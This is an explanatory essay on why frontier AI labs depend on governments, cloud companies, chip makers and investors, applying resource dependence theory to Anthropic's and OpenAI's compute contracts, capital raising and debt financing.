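# What makes AI labs dependent on governments and other powerful sponsors: compute costs, capital and formal rules

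## What it means for an AI lab to depend on a sponsor

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that develops AI models among the most capable yet built. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models run the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models also write software, and other companies pay to build products with them. A lab needs computing power on a scale that few organisations own, money to pay for much of it before customers' payments cover it, and the legal right to build and sell its models. A sponsor is a government, company or investor that gives a lab something it needs and can attach conditions to that support.

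### Training, serving and the bills they produce

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Training means adjusting those numbers, usually over weeks or months, until the model's outputs are good. Engineers run many experiments first, then train the model on thousands of specialised chips working together. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model for its users. Each answer takes a little computing, so the cost of serving rises with use.

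In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) lists what AI needs besides chips: memory, networking, data-centre space, electricity, cooling and skilled labour. Marciniak argues that the resulting fixed costs favour firms that can pay for large projects internally or reserve scarce capacity years ahead.

Losing a computing supplier delays a lab's next model if the lab used that capacity for training. If it used the capacity to serve customers, it has to turn them away the same day while still paying its bills. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warns investors of a related mismatch in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, since its revenue mostly depends on use but many of its infrastructure costs are fixed.

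### In-house, independent and state-favoured labs

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division are part of companies that earn most of their money from advertising and own large data centres. An in-house lab's main sponsor is its parent company, which it cannot replace. The parent is much less dependent on others because it can fund a good deal of training from its profits, though it still buys from chip makers and needs governments' permission for some of what it does.

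OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent of that kind. They raise capital from outside, rent much of their computing and sell access to their models. They are independent in ownership but not necessarily self-sufficient. Anthropic rents some of its computing from SpaceXAI, which makes the rival Grok models. The cost is up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029, according to the prospectus, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

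A state-favoured lab receives money, computing power or purchase orders through a government's efforts because that government wants a capable developer at home. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems, and they treat reliance on foreign models as a security risk for other countries. They also doubt that a country starting with little capability could train models at the leaders' pace, so government support may keep a lab running without bringing it to the frontier. This category overlaps with the others because a lab can have both private shareholders and a government patron.

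### What dependence is

The basic definition of dependence comes from sociology. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) treated power as a property of a relation, so calling a person or group "powerful" is incomplete without saying over whom. Actor A depends more on actor B the more A wants something B controls, and less the more easily A can get it elsewhere. An alternative reduces dependence very little if it is ruinously expensive. In one of Emerson's examples, a home builder's dependence on a loan agency varies with how much he wants the house and how readily other agencies would lend.

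Emerson then defined B's power over A as the amount of resistance from A that B could overcome, and set it equal to A's dependence on B (Pba = Dab). Power in this sense is a potential that becomes visible only when B asks for something A would rather not give. An investor that has never interfered with a lab may therefore have a great deal of power over it or none, and the lack of interference so far is weak evidence either way.

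In *The External Control of Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) developed this idea into a general account of organisations, now called resource dependence theory. They asked how important a resource is to an organisation, how much discretion its holder has over it, and how many alternatives exist.

A resource's importance to an organisation depends on its quantity and its criticality. Quantity is the resource's share of what the organisation buys. Steel, for example, makes up much more of a car maker's purchases than a computer maker's. Criticality depends on how well the organisation could carry on without the resource. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, points out that a resource can make up a tiny part of total costs and still be critical. An export licence may cost a lab almost nothing in fees, but a refusal can close every foreign market to it.

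A supplier has more hold over a firm when it is free to stop supplying that firm. Firms could not operate without electricity, but few fear the electricity company, because it may not simply refuse to sell to them. Similarly, a cloud company bound by a ten-year contract has less hold over a lab than one that renews month by month, even if both supply the same number of chips.

Alternatives are easy to overcount because they may depend on the same supplier. Marciniak notes that several models which look like competitors may run on the same cloud or on chips from the same supplier. Cloud and chip suppliers can have a shared dependency too. Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure, but its prospectus also lists a single manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, as a significant vulnerability, according to NDTV Profit. Having four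 suppliers protects Anthropic well in a dispute with one of them, but would help little if Taiwan were blockaded.

Pfeffer and Salancik had some evidence that dependence changes what firms do. They asked Israeli managers how much return they would give up to invest in a development area that the government had created. The more of a firm's sales went to the government, the more return its managers said they were willing to give up. In a companion study of American defence contractors and affirmative-action law, firms that relied more heavily on government business replied more favourably to women seeking jobs. Both results are correlations, and the Israeli one rests on what managers said they would do.

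Later scholars have criticised the theory. Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint, absorption*, called it more an appealing metaphor than a foundation for testable research. Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, reviewed every article citing the 1978 book in 29 leading journals and found that the vast majority of the citations were ceremonial, but judged that the theory's specific predictions about mergers, alliances and boards had mostly held up. Nienhüser, who rates the evidence highly, concedes that Pfeffer and Salancik never worked out when an organisation will comply with a demand or resist it. The theory is more reliable for identifying what to check than for predicting how a particular lab will behave.

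### Why dependence can run both ways

A lab's sponsors usually need something from the lab as well. The textbook case of mutual dependence is General Motors and its supplier Fisher Body. According to *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009), General Motors depended on Fisher because no other company could supply car bodies in volume, and Fisher depended on General Motors because it sold most of its output to them.

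Anthropic's ties to Amazon and Google are more complicated, because the two companies invest in Anthropic, supply its computing, sell its models and compete with it in AI. About 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 passed through them, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). But Anthropic has also promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, according to the Hindustan Times's report on the prospectus. If the relationship broke down, Amazon would lose a very large customer and probably much of the value of its stake.

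The sponsor's dependence on the lab does not cancel out the lab's dependence on the sponsor. Emerson defined a power advantage as the difference between the two sides' power, but he insisted that each side still has power over the other when that difference is zero. He compared Leopold and Loeb, who committed a murder together, with a pair of casual friends. Power is balanced in both relationships, but only Leopold and Loeb could each make the other do almost anything. Gulati and Sytch (2007) draw the same distinction for firms, separating the sum of two companies' dependence on each other from the inequality between them. A lab and a cloud company with a great deal at stake in each other may both lose freedom of action, but the larger of them can usually wait longer in a dispute because it has other businesses.

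Emerson listed four ways a weaker party can try to change the terms. It can want the resource less, find other sources, make the stronger party want more from it, or deny the stronger party other partners. For a lab, this might mean building models that need less computing, signing with another cloud company, adopting a supplier's own chips so that the supplier needs it as a showcase, or bargaining jointly with other labs (which competition law may forbid). Davis and Cobb rank the usual tactics by how much freedom the weaker party gives up. It gives up the least by keeping several suppliers, more by entering alliances and joint ventures, more still by giving the sponsor a board seat, and the most by merging. An in-house lab is at the merger end of this scale, because it has secured its supplies by giving up the option of leaving.

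A lab that relies on many sponsors has less to fear from any one of them, but it has more demands to reconcile. The parties an organisation relies on want different things, and a concession to one can antagonise another. Wry and colleagues think researchers have neglected this problem.

### Money, supplies and permission

These three forms of dependence differ because a lab has different alternatives in each. Money from one investor works as well as money from another, so a lab that loses a backer can look for a new one wherever investors have cash and confidence. Computing capacity is harder to replace because chips and data centres take time to build, and software written for one kind of chip may need rework for another. In a shortage, money alone does not get a lab more capacity quickly.

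A lab depends on a government for permission when it needs that government's legal consent to sell, release or buy something, whether or not the government pays for anything. Only the US government issues American export licences, for example. A lab that cannot get one can go to court, lobby for a change in the rules or give up the business that requires it. Woodward and Rogoyski write that Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models worldwide in June 2026 after a US directive required licences for any foreign user.

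One sponsor can have several of these kinds of power over a lab. A cloud company that has bought shares in a lab provides both money and computing power, and a government that leases land for a data centre may also license the chips used there.

### The withdrawal test

Such different sponsors can be compared by asking what the lab would lose if the sponsor withdrew and how soon the lab could replace it. The loss reflects how important the resource is, and the delay reflects how good the alternatives are. The comparison should also consider the sponsor's discretion, meaning whether it is free to withdraw at all.

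The share of compute a lab gets from one supplier is a poor measure of dependence by itself, because it leaves out how long the lab would need to replace that supply. In a hypothetical case, Lab A and Lab B each get 40% of their compute from one supplier, but Lab A could replace it in three months and Lab B would need two years. If the supplier withdrew, each lab's needs stayed constant, and no replacement capacity arrived until the end of that time, Lab A would lose the equivalent of 1.2 months of its full compute supply and Lab B would lose 9.6 months.

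| Invented example | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute from the supplier | 40% | 40% |
| Time needed to replace it | 3 months | 24 months |
| Compute lost if the supplier leaves at once | 1.2 months' worth | 9.6 months' worth |
| Compute lost if the supplier gives 3 months' notice | none | 8.4 months' worth |

Suppose the supplier demands an exclusive licence that each lab values at four months of its compute. Lab A refuses because it would lose only 1.2 months' worth from an immediate break, but Lab B signs. Although the supplier provides the same share of compute to both labs, it has power only over Lab B, whose resistance it can overcome, which is what Emerson means by power.

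The effect of losing compute also depends on what the lab was using it for. If each lab uses 60% of its compute for serving and 40% for training, either could keep all its customers by stopping training. Lab A would then release its next model about three months late. Lab B would train nothing for two years and, at the current pace of releases, would probably no longer be a frontier lab.

Real cases are harder to judge, mainly because replacement times change. A lab can find new computing capacity quickly when plenty is available, but can hardly find any when every competitor is looking for it. The length of a contract can also be misleading. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites SpaceX's prospectus for an agreement under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, though either side could cancel on ninety days' notice. The relevant comparison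 is between those ninety days and the time Anthropic would need to find the same capacity elsewhere.

### Three claims about who holds power over labs

The first claim is that compute costs make labs dependent on a few very large companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that labs must ally with cloud companies to train and run their models. The claim would be false if labs could switch suppliers within months without losing much.

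The second is that deep capital markets free labs, because a lab that can raise enough money from enough investors need not accept any one backer's terms. Anthropic, for example, has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand, according to the commentator Zvi's reading of its prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It is less clear that money can buy computing capacity that other companies already control.

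The third claim is that the law gives states final authority over AI labs, whoever funds them. This would be wrong, or at least too strong, if courts regularly overturned government orders to labs or if labs could move their business beyond a state's reach.

The claims are compatible. In the same year, a lab could be independent of its investors, dependent on two cloud companies and subject to the decisions of a licensing office.

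Formal rules can give governments power over labs, but they can also limit sponsors and change costs. A licence requirement creates dependence where none existed. By contrast, American law has barred competing companies from sharing directors since the Clayton Act of 1914, as Davis and Cobb note. This limits how a cloud company could supervise a lab it competes with. Ohio has introduced special electricity tariffs for data centres, which Marciniak describes as an attempt to put more of the infrastructure risk on large users. Such a tariff gives no official a veto over any model, but it can raise the price of computing and so the amount of money a lab needs.

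## What computing costs, and who supplies it

For years, people usually measured the cost of frontier AI by the price of a single training run. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that price from the costs of chips, energy and staff, counting only the share of the chips' working life used in training. By this measure, the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, costs rise roughly eightyfold in five years. They projected that training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

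More recent figures cover a lab's whole computing bill, which is a better guide to dependence because a supplier that withdraws takes away capacity for experiments and customers as well as for the final training run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and testimony from its president, Greg Brockman, that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion in 2025 and, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than half of its operating expenses. These totals include both training and serving, so their growth is not directly comparable with the earlier estimate of 2.4, but both labs' bills are at least tripling in a year.

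### Why research costs more than serving

Anthropic's prospectus is the first detailed public account of how an independent frontier lab uses its compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down the first half of 2026 into the four lines below. The total and the cost of serving customers come from the filing, and the other two are the outlet's estimates.

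| Use of compute, January to June 2026 | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access to Claude (at most) | $0.64 billion | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | $5.93 billion | 66% |
| Total | $8.95 billion | 100% |

Research can cost this much because the training run that produces a released model is the last of a long series. Researchers try changes to the data or the training method on small models, discard most of them, and repeat the promising ones at larger and larger scale. Anthropic's figure also includes its own staff's use of Claude. Serving gets cheaper per unit of work. Anthropic told investors that Opus 5.5, released in September, costs about 40% less per task than its predecessor, because of a lower price and better efficiency.

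A lab also pays this year for research on models that will earn money next year, so research spending always looks high at a lab that is growing quickly. Anthropic says that demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, so it would have spent more on serving its models if it had had more chips.

The split shows that Anthropic's dependence comes mostly from the compute it needs to stay at the frontier. A lab that only wanted to keep selling its current model could manage with perhaps a third of the compute, until a competitor released something better. The research share also gives Anthropic a reserve if a supplier fails, because the company runs its chips as one pool and can move them from experiments to serving customers.

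### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic has committed to spend far more on computing than it has spent so far. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that by November 2026 its purchase contracts and leases added up to about $895.4 billion, almost all of it for computing capacity and the infrastructure around it. About $69.8 billion of that is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that $447.5 billion is due by the end of 2030 and the rest from 2031 to 2045. If the 2030 figure includes the first year's payments, as it appears to, Anthropic owes about $378 billion between October 2027 and December 2030, or roughly $116 billion a year.

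Seven suppliers account for most of the total. Some rent out Nvidia's graphics processors, the most widely used AI chips. Google and Amazon also offer their own chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and Broadcom produces the TPUs. Nscale and Lambda are younger cloud companies that specialise in AI. The September figures below come mainly from a confidential draft that Reuters saw, reported in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The exit terms come from Tom's Hardware.

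| Supplier | September draft | November amendment | Term | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPUs) | $161.2 billion | about $161 billion | Five-year leases | Only on a default |
| Google (TPUs) | $111.1 billion | $121.3 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and does not repair it |
| SpaceX's AI unit (Nvidia) | up to $84.5 billion | up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
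| Amazon (Trainium and others) | $110 billion | $110 billion | To April 2036 | Same terms as Google |
| Microsoft (Nvidia) | $31.4 billion | $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | As with Google, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale (Nvidia) | up to $86 billion with Lambda | $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | On serious breach or missed delivery and availability targets |
| Lambda (Nvidia) | see Nscale | $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | $34.9 billion lapses if Lambda cannot secure a site in time |

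The several totals that the press published in the weeks before the listing differ mostly because they include different things. The $518 billion that Reuters reported in September is the sum of deals with six partners: the first five in the table, plus the chip maker AMD, whose deal is for more than $20 billion of hardware. It leaves out Nscale and Lambda, whose contracts the Wall Street Journal found in a draft, as Zvi notes. Anthropic cannot cancel four of the six deals. Those four total $413.7 billion, which is the basis for the draft's "about 80 per cent".

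Two reports give different accounts of a $417 billion figure for Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, summarising Fortune, dates it to the end of 2025. Finanzen.net's *Anthropic-Aktie kommt* describes it as minimum payments under contracts that Anthropic signed or extended after January 2026. The second account fits better, because Anthropic's purchase commitments at the end of 2025 were only about $55 billion and several of the largest contracts begin in the spring of 2026.

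The largest pre-amendment total, $807 billion, counts each deal named in the October filing at its highest value. It includes the AMD hardware and $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031, neither of which carries a fixed commitment. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating that total as fixed liabilities.

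Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, left the figures for its obligations blank, as did all the earlier confidential drafts, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. The amendment of November 2 put those obligations at about $320 billion, including $313.8 billion in purchase commitments, and gave a wider total of $895.4 billion that also covers contracts signed after September 30. The wider total excludes Google chips and AMD hardware without fixed prices, which Anthropic estimated at another $150 billion to $175 billion. It still exceeds the $807 billion because the seven suppliers in the table account for only about $644 billion of it. The remaining $250 billion or so is for deals that the October filing mentioned but didn't describe, probably including long data-centre leases.

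About $213.8 billion of the final number is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, sites and regulatory approval, Infobae reports. That leaves roughly $682 billion without such provisions. Corey Quinn, a cloud economist at the software vendor Duckbill, said the ten-year Amazon contract, twice the usual length, would almost certainly be renegotiated well before it ends, according to Mint. If he is right, the later payments are best treated as a starting point for negotiation, and the final terms will depend on which side needs the other more in 2030.

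### How a contract becomes leverage

A supplier's hold over a lab starts with the lab's need to order computing capacity far in advance. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, so it has to guess how many customers it will have. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that buying too much erodes a lab's margins, while buying too little forces it to turn customers away. Anthropic guessed too low, and paying users ran into usage limits and outages as its revenue in the first half of 2026 reached fourteen times that of a year earlier. Mint reports that Anthropic admits in its prospectus that it had significantly underestimated its needs in the past, and that the shortage affected both product development and deployment.

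A lab that has once underestimated its computing needs has good reason to commit to more capacity, but it must pay for all the capacity it commits to. Anthropic must pay Google the difference if its spending falls below the contract's minimum, and its Amazon contract has similar terms. If a lab books $10 billion of capacity for a year and needs only 70% of it, it still pays $10 billion, so each unit it uses costs 43% more than planned. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts these obligations with customers' freedom to leave at any time.

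The minimum payment also weakens the lab in a later dispute with its supplier. A customer's best threat is normally to take its business elsewhere, but a lab that has not used up its minimum would pay twice for the same work if it moved.

A long contract binds the supplier too. For example, neither Broadcom nor Anthropic can cancel its leases unless there is a default. The supplier has the most discretion over additional chips, earlier delivery and the price at renewal.

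Software also makes it harder to switch suppliers, because Nvidia's chips, TPUs and Trainium move data and divide up calculations differently. Anthropic has done more about this than most customers could, by building software that distributes work across Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. According to UA.News, the company credits this software with lowering costs and reducing its reliance on any one supplier. Anthropic made a similar claim when it announced its expanded deal with Google and Broadcom, but added that Amazon remained its primary cloud provider and training partner.

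But flexible software is of limited use if few places can run the work. Andrew Giudici, an official at the rating agency KBRA, points out that TPUs would be harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia chips because fewer customers can use them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. He was concerned about lenders, but the smaller market also means that Anthropic has fewer other sources of TPU capacity and the chips' owners have fewer other tenants. Amazon is in a similar position with the Indiana data centre it built exclusively for Anthropic around Amazon's own chips.

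### When capacity runs short

In the third quarter of 2026, demand exceeded the capacity Anthropic had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at prices it describes as significantly higher than those of its long contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Subtracting the first-half figure from the nine-month one gives a compute bill of about $9.9 billion for the quarter, so the short-term purchase equaled about half of that. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.72. An operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million, though a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation programme also contributed.

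Anthropic found $5 billion of capacity within a quarter, in a tight market, from suppliers who had not reserved it for anyone else. This is evidence against the strongest claims about dependence. A lab with enough money can buy its way out of a shortfall of that size, but it cannot choose the price. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30% from the start of 2026 to May, and names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. The two labs were bidding against each other for the same spare machines.

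Chips are scarce, and the companies that allocate much of Anthropic's supply also sell competing models. RTTNews (2026), citing reports of a leaked draft of the prospectus, says that Anthropic was struggling to secure enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft because those companies increasingly saw it as a competitor. Anthropic itself puts it more mildly, warning that the three companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its interests, and that a supplier could reduce its compute, change the price or end the supply.

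The contracts do not look like a boycott, since Google's minimum rose by about $10 billion and Microsoft's by $13.5 billion between the September draft and the November amendment. Both companies also bought shares in a private placement alongside the listing. If the cloud companies are withholding anything, it is more likely the next batch of chips or a better delivery date, and outsiders cannot see those decisions. According to Epoch AI, Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. DeepMind and Google's other services share the rest, so any additional chip for Anthropic is one that DeepMind does not get. The conflict of interest is therefore real and the reports are plausible, but they come second-hand from a draft, and nobody has documented a refusal.

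SpaceX is the more worrying case. It is also a rival, and the ninety-day exit clause can be used once the initial periods expire in January and March 2027. Tom's Hardware counts the Nvidia deals other than Microsoft's as the easiest for Anthropic to leave, but SpaceX can use the exit clause too.

Once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which is expected in December 2026, Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic's entire compute bill in the third quarter of 2026. Before the public filing, PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, counting duplicate capacity, reworked systems and slower service. Anthropic could afford that, but finding new capacity in time would be harder. If ordinary capacity takes 12 to 18 months to arrange, 90 days' notice leaves a gap of 9 to 15 months. Anthropic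 could fill part of the gap on the short-term market, but in one quarter it would have to replace almost twice what it bought there in the third quarter. Its new TPU capacity, due from 2027, would help unless Anthropic had already assigned it to something else.

The Amazon contract gives Anthropic a fairly secure supply of computing but limits its flexibility, while the SpaceX contract is more flexible and less secure. Anthropic appears to have wanted some of each, which is a sensible hedge against misjudging demand. However, SpaceX, a competitor, can still withdraw a large part of Anthropic's computing on ninety days' notice.

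### Does the need for compute entrench the cloud companies?

The AI Now Institute argues that labs must ally with the few companies that own enough computing. These alliances bring the cloud companies revenue and access to the best models, which helps them pay for new data centres and leaves newcomers further behind. On this view, the success of a lab like Anthropic strengthens the companies it might have displaced.

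Anthropic's commitments partly contradict the description of AI labs as "dependent on big cloud companies". Amazon, Google and Microsoft account for 31% of its contractual obligations, Mint reports, and Anthropic has been working to lower that share. Under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, it leases computing capacity itself, while other companies provide the land and power and operate the data centres. The stated aim is to rely less on suppliers that compete with it. OpenAI has also widened its choice of suppliers, adding Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026, according to Epoch AI.

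The 31% understates Anthropic's dependence on the three cloud companies because it leaves out the Broadcom leases, which are for chips that Google designed. Adding them raises the share tied to the three companies or their chips to about 49%. Anthropic's technology therefore comes from far fewer companies than it pays. Google's designs alone account for nearly a third of the total through the two contracts, not counting a further $125 billion to $150 billion of TPUs expected from 2028. Google also guarantees the rent on one of Anthropic's leased data centres.

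The new suppliers can also provide less today than their contracts suggest. Lambda still has to secure a site for most of its contract, and AMD's first chips arrive in 2027. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Indiana campus alone gave Anthropic computing power equal to about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the unit Epoch AI uses. Epoch AI tentatively puts Anthropic's total at one million or more. Anthropic could hardly have lost Amazon then without stopping most of its research.

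The other half of the argument is that nobody else has the compute. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were running.

| Lab | Computing it used at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | probably over 1 million |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 600,000 to 700,000 |
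| Google DeepMind | slightly under half of Google's roughly 4 million in operation |
| Meta's frontier division | perhaps half of what Meta owned, itself about a tenth of the world total |

Together these five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing. The rest ran smaller labs' models, recommendation systems for advertising and social media, and research in fields such as biology. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate is uncertain. It assumes chips take three months to go into service, but if they take six, only 12 million were running and every lab's share was higher.

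Epoch AI's figures weaken AI Now's view less than they seem to, because they mainly describe who uses the chips, and AI Now's argument is about who owns them. A lab could in principle outbid other users for more than half the world's chips, but Google alone owned about a quarter of the total. Much of the computing that frontier labs do not use is held by companies that have their own plans for it and may not give it up even for a high bid.

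The leading labs also have less and less room to grow faster than the world's supply of computing power. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, and the world's supply about threefold. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two leading labs start with 20% of the world's compute and these growth rates continue. Their share grows by a third each year and reaches roughly 80% within five years. Well before then, chip makers' production capacity would limit the labs' growth, and a place in the queue for chips would matter more than money.

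AI Now's argument is therefore strongest in the short run and for the cloud companies as a group. Unless its parent company has data centres, no frontier lab could leave all the cloud companies within a year and stay at the frontier. The argument is weaker for any single cloud company, because two years of contracts have given Anthropic real alternatives to each. It also overstates the importance of clouds relative to chips. The money Anthropic has moved away from Amazon, Google and Microsoft has gone largely to Broadcom and to companies that rent out Nvidia's hardware, so some of the power has moved one step up the supply chain.

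### Why governments stopped being the obvious source

Governments used to own the largest computers, and a scientist who needed one applied to a national laboratory. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) tracks the shift to company ownership using data on about 500 machines from 2019 to 2025. Companies' share of their total computing power rose from about 40% to about 80%, and the hardware cost of the leading machine doubled every year.

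Public budgets seldom keep pace with costs that double every year. An agency that replaces its main computer every five years would need 32 times as much money each time. The most expensive government machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, cost about $600 million and is used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. The leading private machine in early 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had about $7 billion worth of hardware.

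Anthropic now rents all of that first Colossus data centre. At the full rate, its monthly payments to SpaceX would buy five supercomputers like El Capitan. The comparison slightly favours the public machine, since a government keeps what it buys and Anthropic does not, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

A rich state could still close the gap. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 3% of US GDP, and governments spend similar sums on defence. But a government that decided to build today would have to wait for chips like every other buyer, and a lab that needed capacity within the year would still have to rent it from a company.

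## Where the capital comes from, and what backers get for it

Few of a frontier lab's backers can withdraw their money. A shareholder who dislikes the lab's plans can sell the shares to someone else, but the lab keeps the cash. A backer's influence therefore has to come from contractual rights, the lab's need for more money, or something else the backer supplies, such as chips.

### OpenAI: from donations to suppliers' money

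OpenAI's founders, including Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Elon Musk, set it up as a non-profit in December 2015 and together pledged $1 billion, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public*. Donors get no shares or claim on profits, and their only leverage is the threat to withhold the next donation. Donations of that size are also too small to fund OpenAI now, since its planned computing bill for 2026 would use up $1 billion in about a week.

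By 2019 OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, so it created a for-profit arm under the non-profit's control. The arm could sell stakes to investors, but their returns were capped at 100 times what they put in, and anything above that went to the non-profit. The real check on investors' influence was the non-profit's control. Outlook Business describes the cap as a way to keep investors from having too much say, but it limited only what they could take out, not their bargaining power. The for-profit arm has since become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns roughly 26% of it.

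Microsoft, one of the earliest and largest investors in OpenAI's for-profit arm, also sold OpenAI computing, so a dispute over the shares could affect the cloud contract. Outlook Business names heavy reliance on Microsoft as one of the two biggest risks that buyers of OpenAI shares would examine.

OpenAI has since found other backers, but many of them are also suppliers. In February 2026 it announced $110 billion from three companies, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI targets mind-boggling $1.2 trillion valuation in shock new funding talks* (2026). Amazon committed $50 billion alongside a large cloud partnership, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank committed $30 billion each. The round closed at $122 billion, about 66% of it from Amazon and Nvidia, and valued OpenAI at $852 billion. It made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft, mainly by giving two more suppliers a similar position.

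SoftBank and venture capital firms such as Thrive Capital, which don't sell chips, want to sell their shares in a lab at a profit, so they care a great deal about when it lists on a stock exchange. This can make the investor the weaker party. When news broke in June that OpenAI might delay its listing, SoftBank could do little except wait. Its investment in OpenAI was due to reach about $65 billion by October 2026, and its own shares fell 13% in one day on the news, according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*.

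Foreign state funds usually invest passively, buying minority stakes without seeking control, partly because American regulators look harder at foreign buyers who want control. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, is among the expected investors in OpenAI's latest round, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). A passive stake gives a state little hold over a lab that has many other willing investors, but more if the lab has few, because the fund can decline to invest again.

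### When the supplier's investment comes back as revenue

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, also raised money from venture firms, including Iconiq, Coatue and Spark, and from its suppliers. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). The deal raised Anthropic's valuation to around $350 billion, from $183 billion two months earlier.

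Critics call this circular financing. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of a lab's shares, and the lab spends the $10 billion on that company's chips, which cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue, but its cash has fallen by $3 billion because it has in effect swapped chips for shares. It will have got those shares cheaply if the lab does well, but if the lab fails, the chip maker loses both a customer and an investment.

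Bahure, in *The economics of the AI boom*, regards OpenAI as the clearest case. OpenAI has promised its suppliers roughly $1.15 trillion over a decade, including about $350 billion to Broadcom, $300 billion to the software and cloud company Oracle and $250 billion to Microsoft. Much of the equity it has raised came from its suppliers. Bahure worries that lenders judge whether a lab can repay by looking at demand for computing, when some of that demand exists only because suppliers paid for it. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, raised the same concern in its 2026 annual report, according to razomua.media's *Five Companies Spend a Trillion Dollars on AI*.

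A lab with paying customers would buy many of the chips even without the supplier's investment, so this circular funding does not make all of the revenue suspect. In that case, supplier equity works much like a discount. The drawback for the lab is that it gets money most easily from companies that expect it to keep buying their products.

### Borrowing against leased chips

Selling shares is an expensive way to pay for equipment, because investors in a fast-growing lab expect very high returns. Lenders accept much lower returns if they can count on being repaid. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind that plan, most of it borrowed by others.

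The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, with Blackstone, another large investment firm, and several banks. They lend to AI XPV Platform, a special purpose vehicle, which is a company that exists only for one deal. It buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments cover the interest and gradually repay the loans. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so that the debt never greatly exceeds the value of the equipment securing it.

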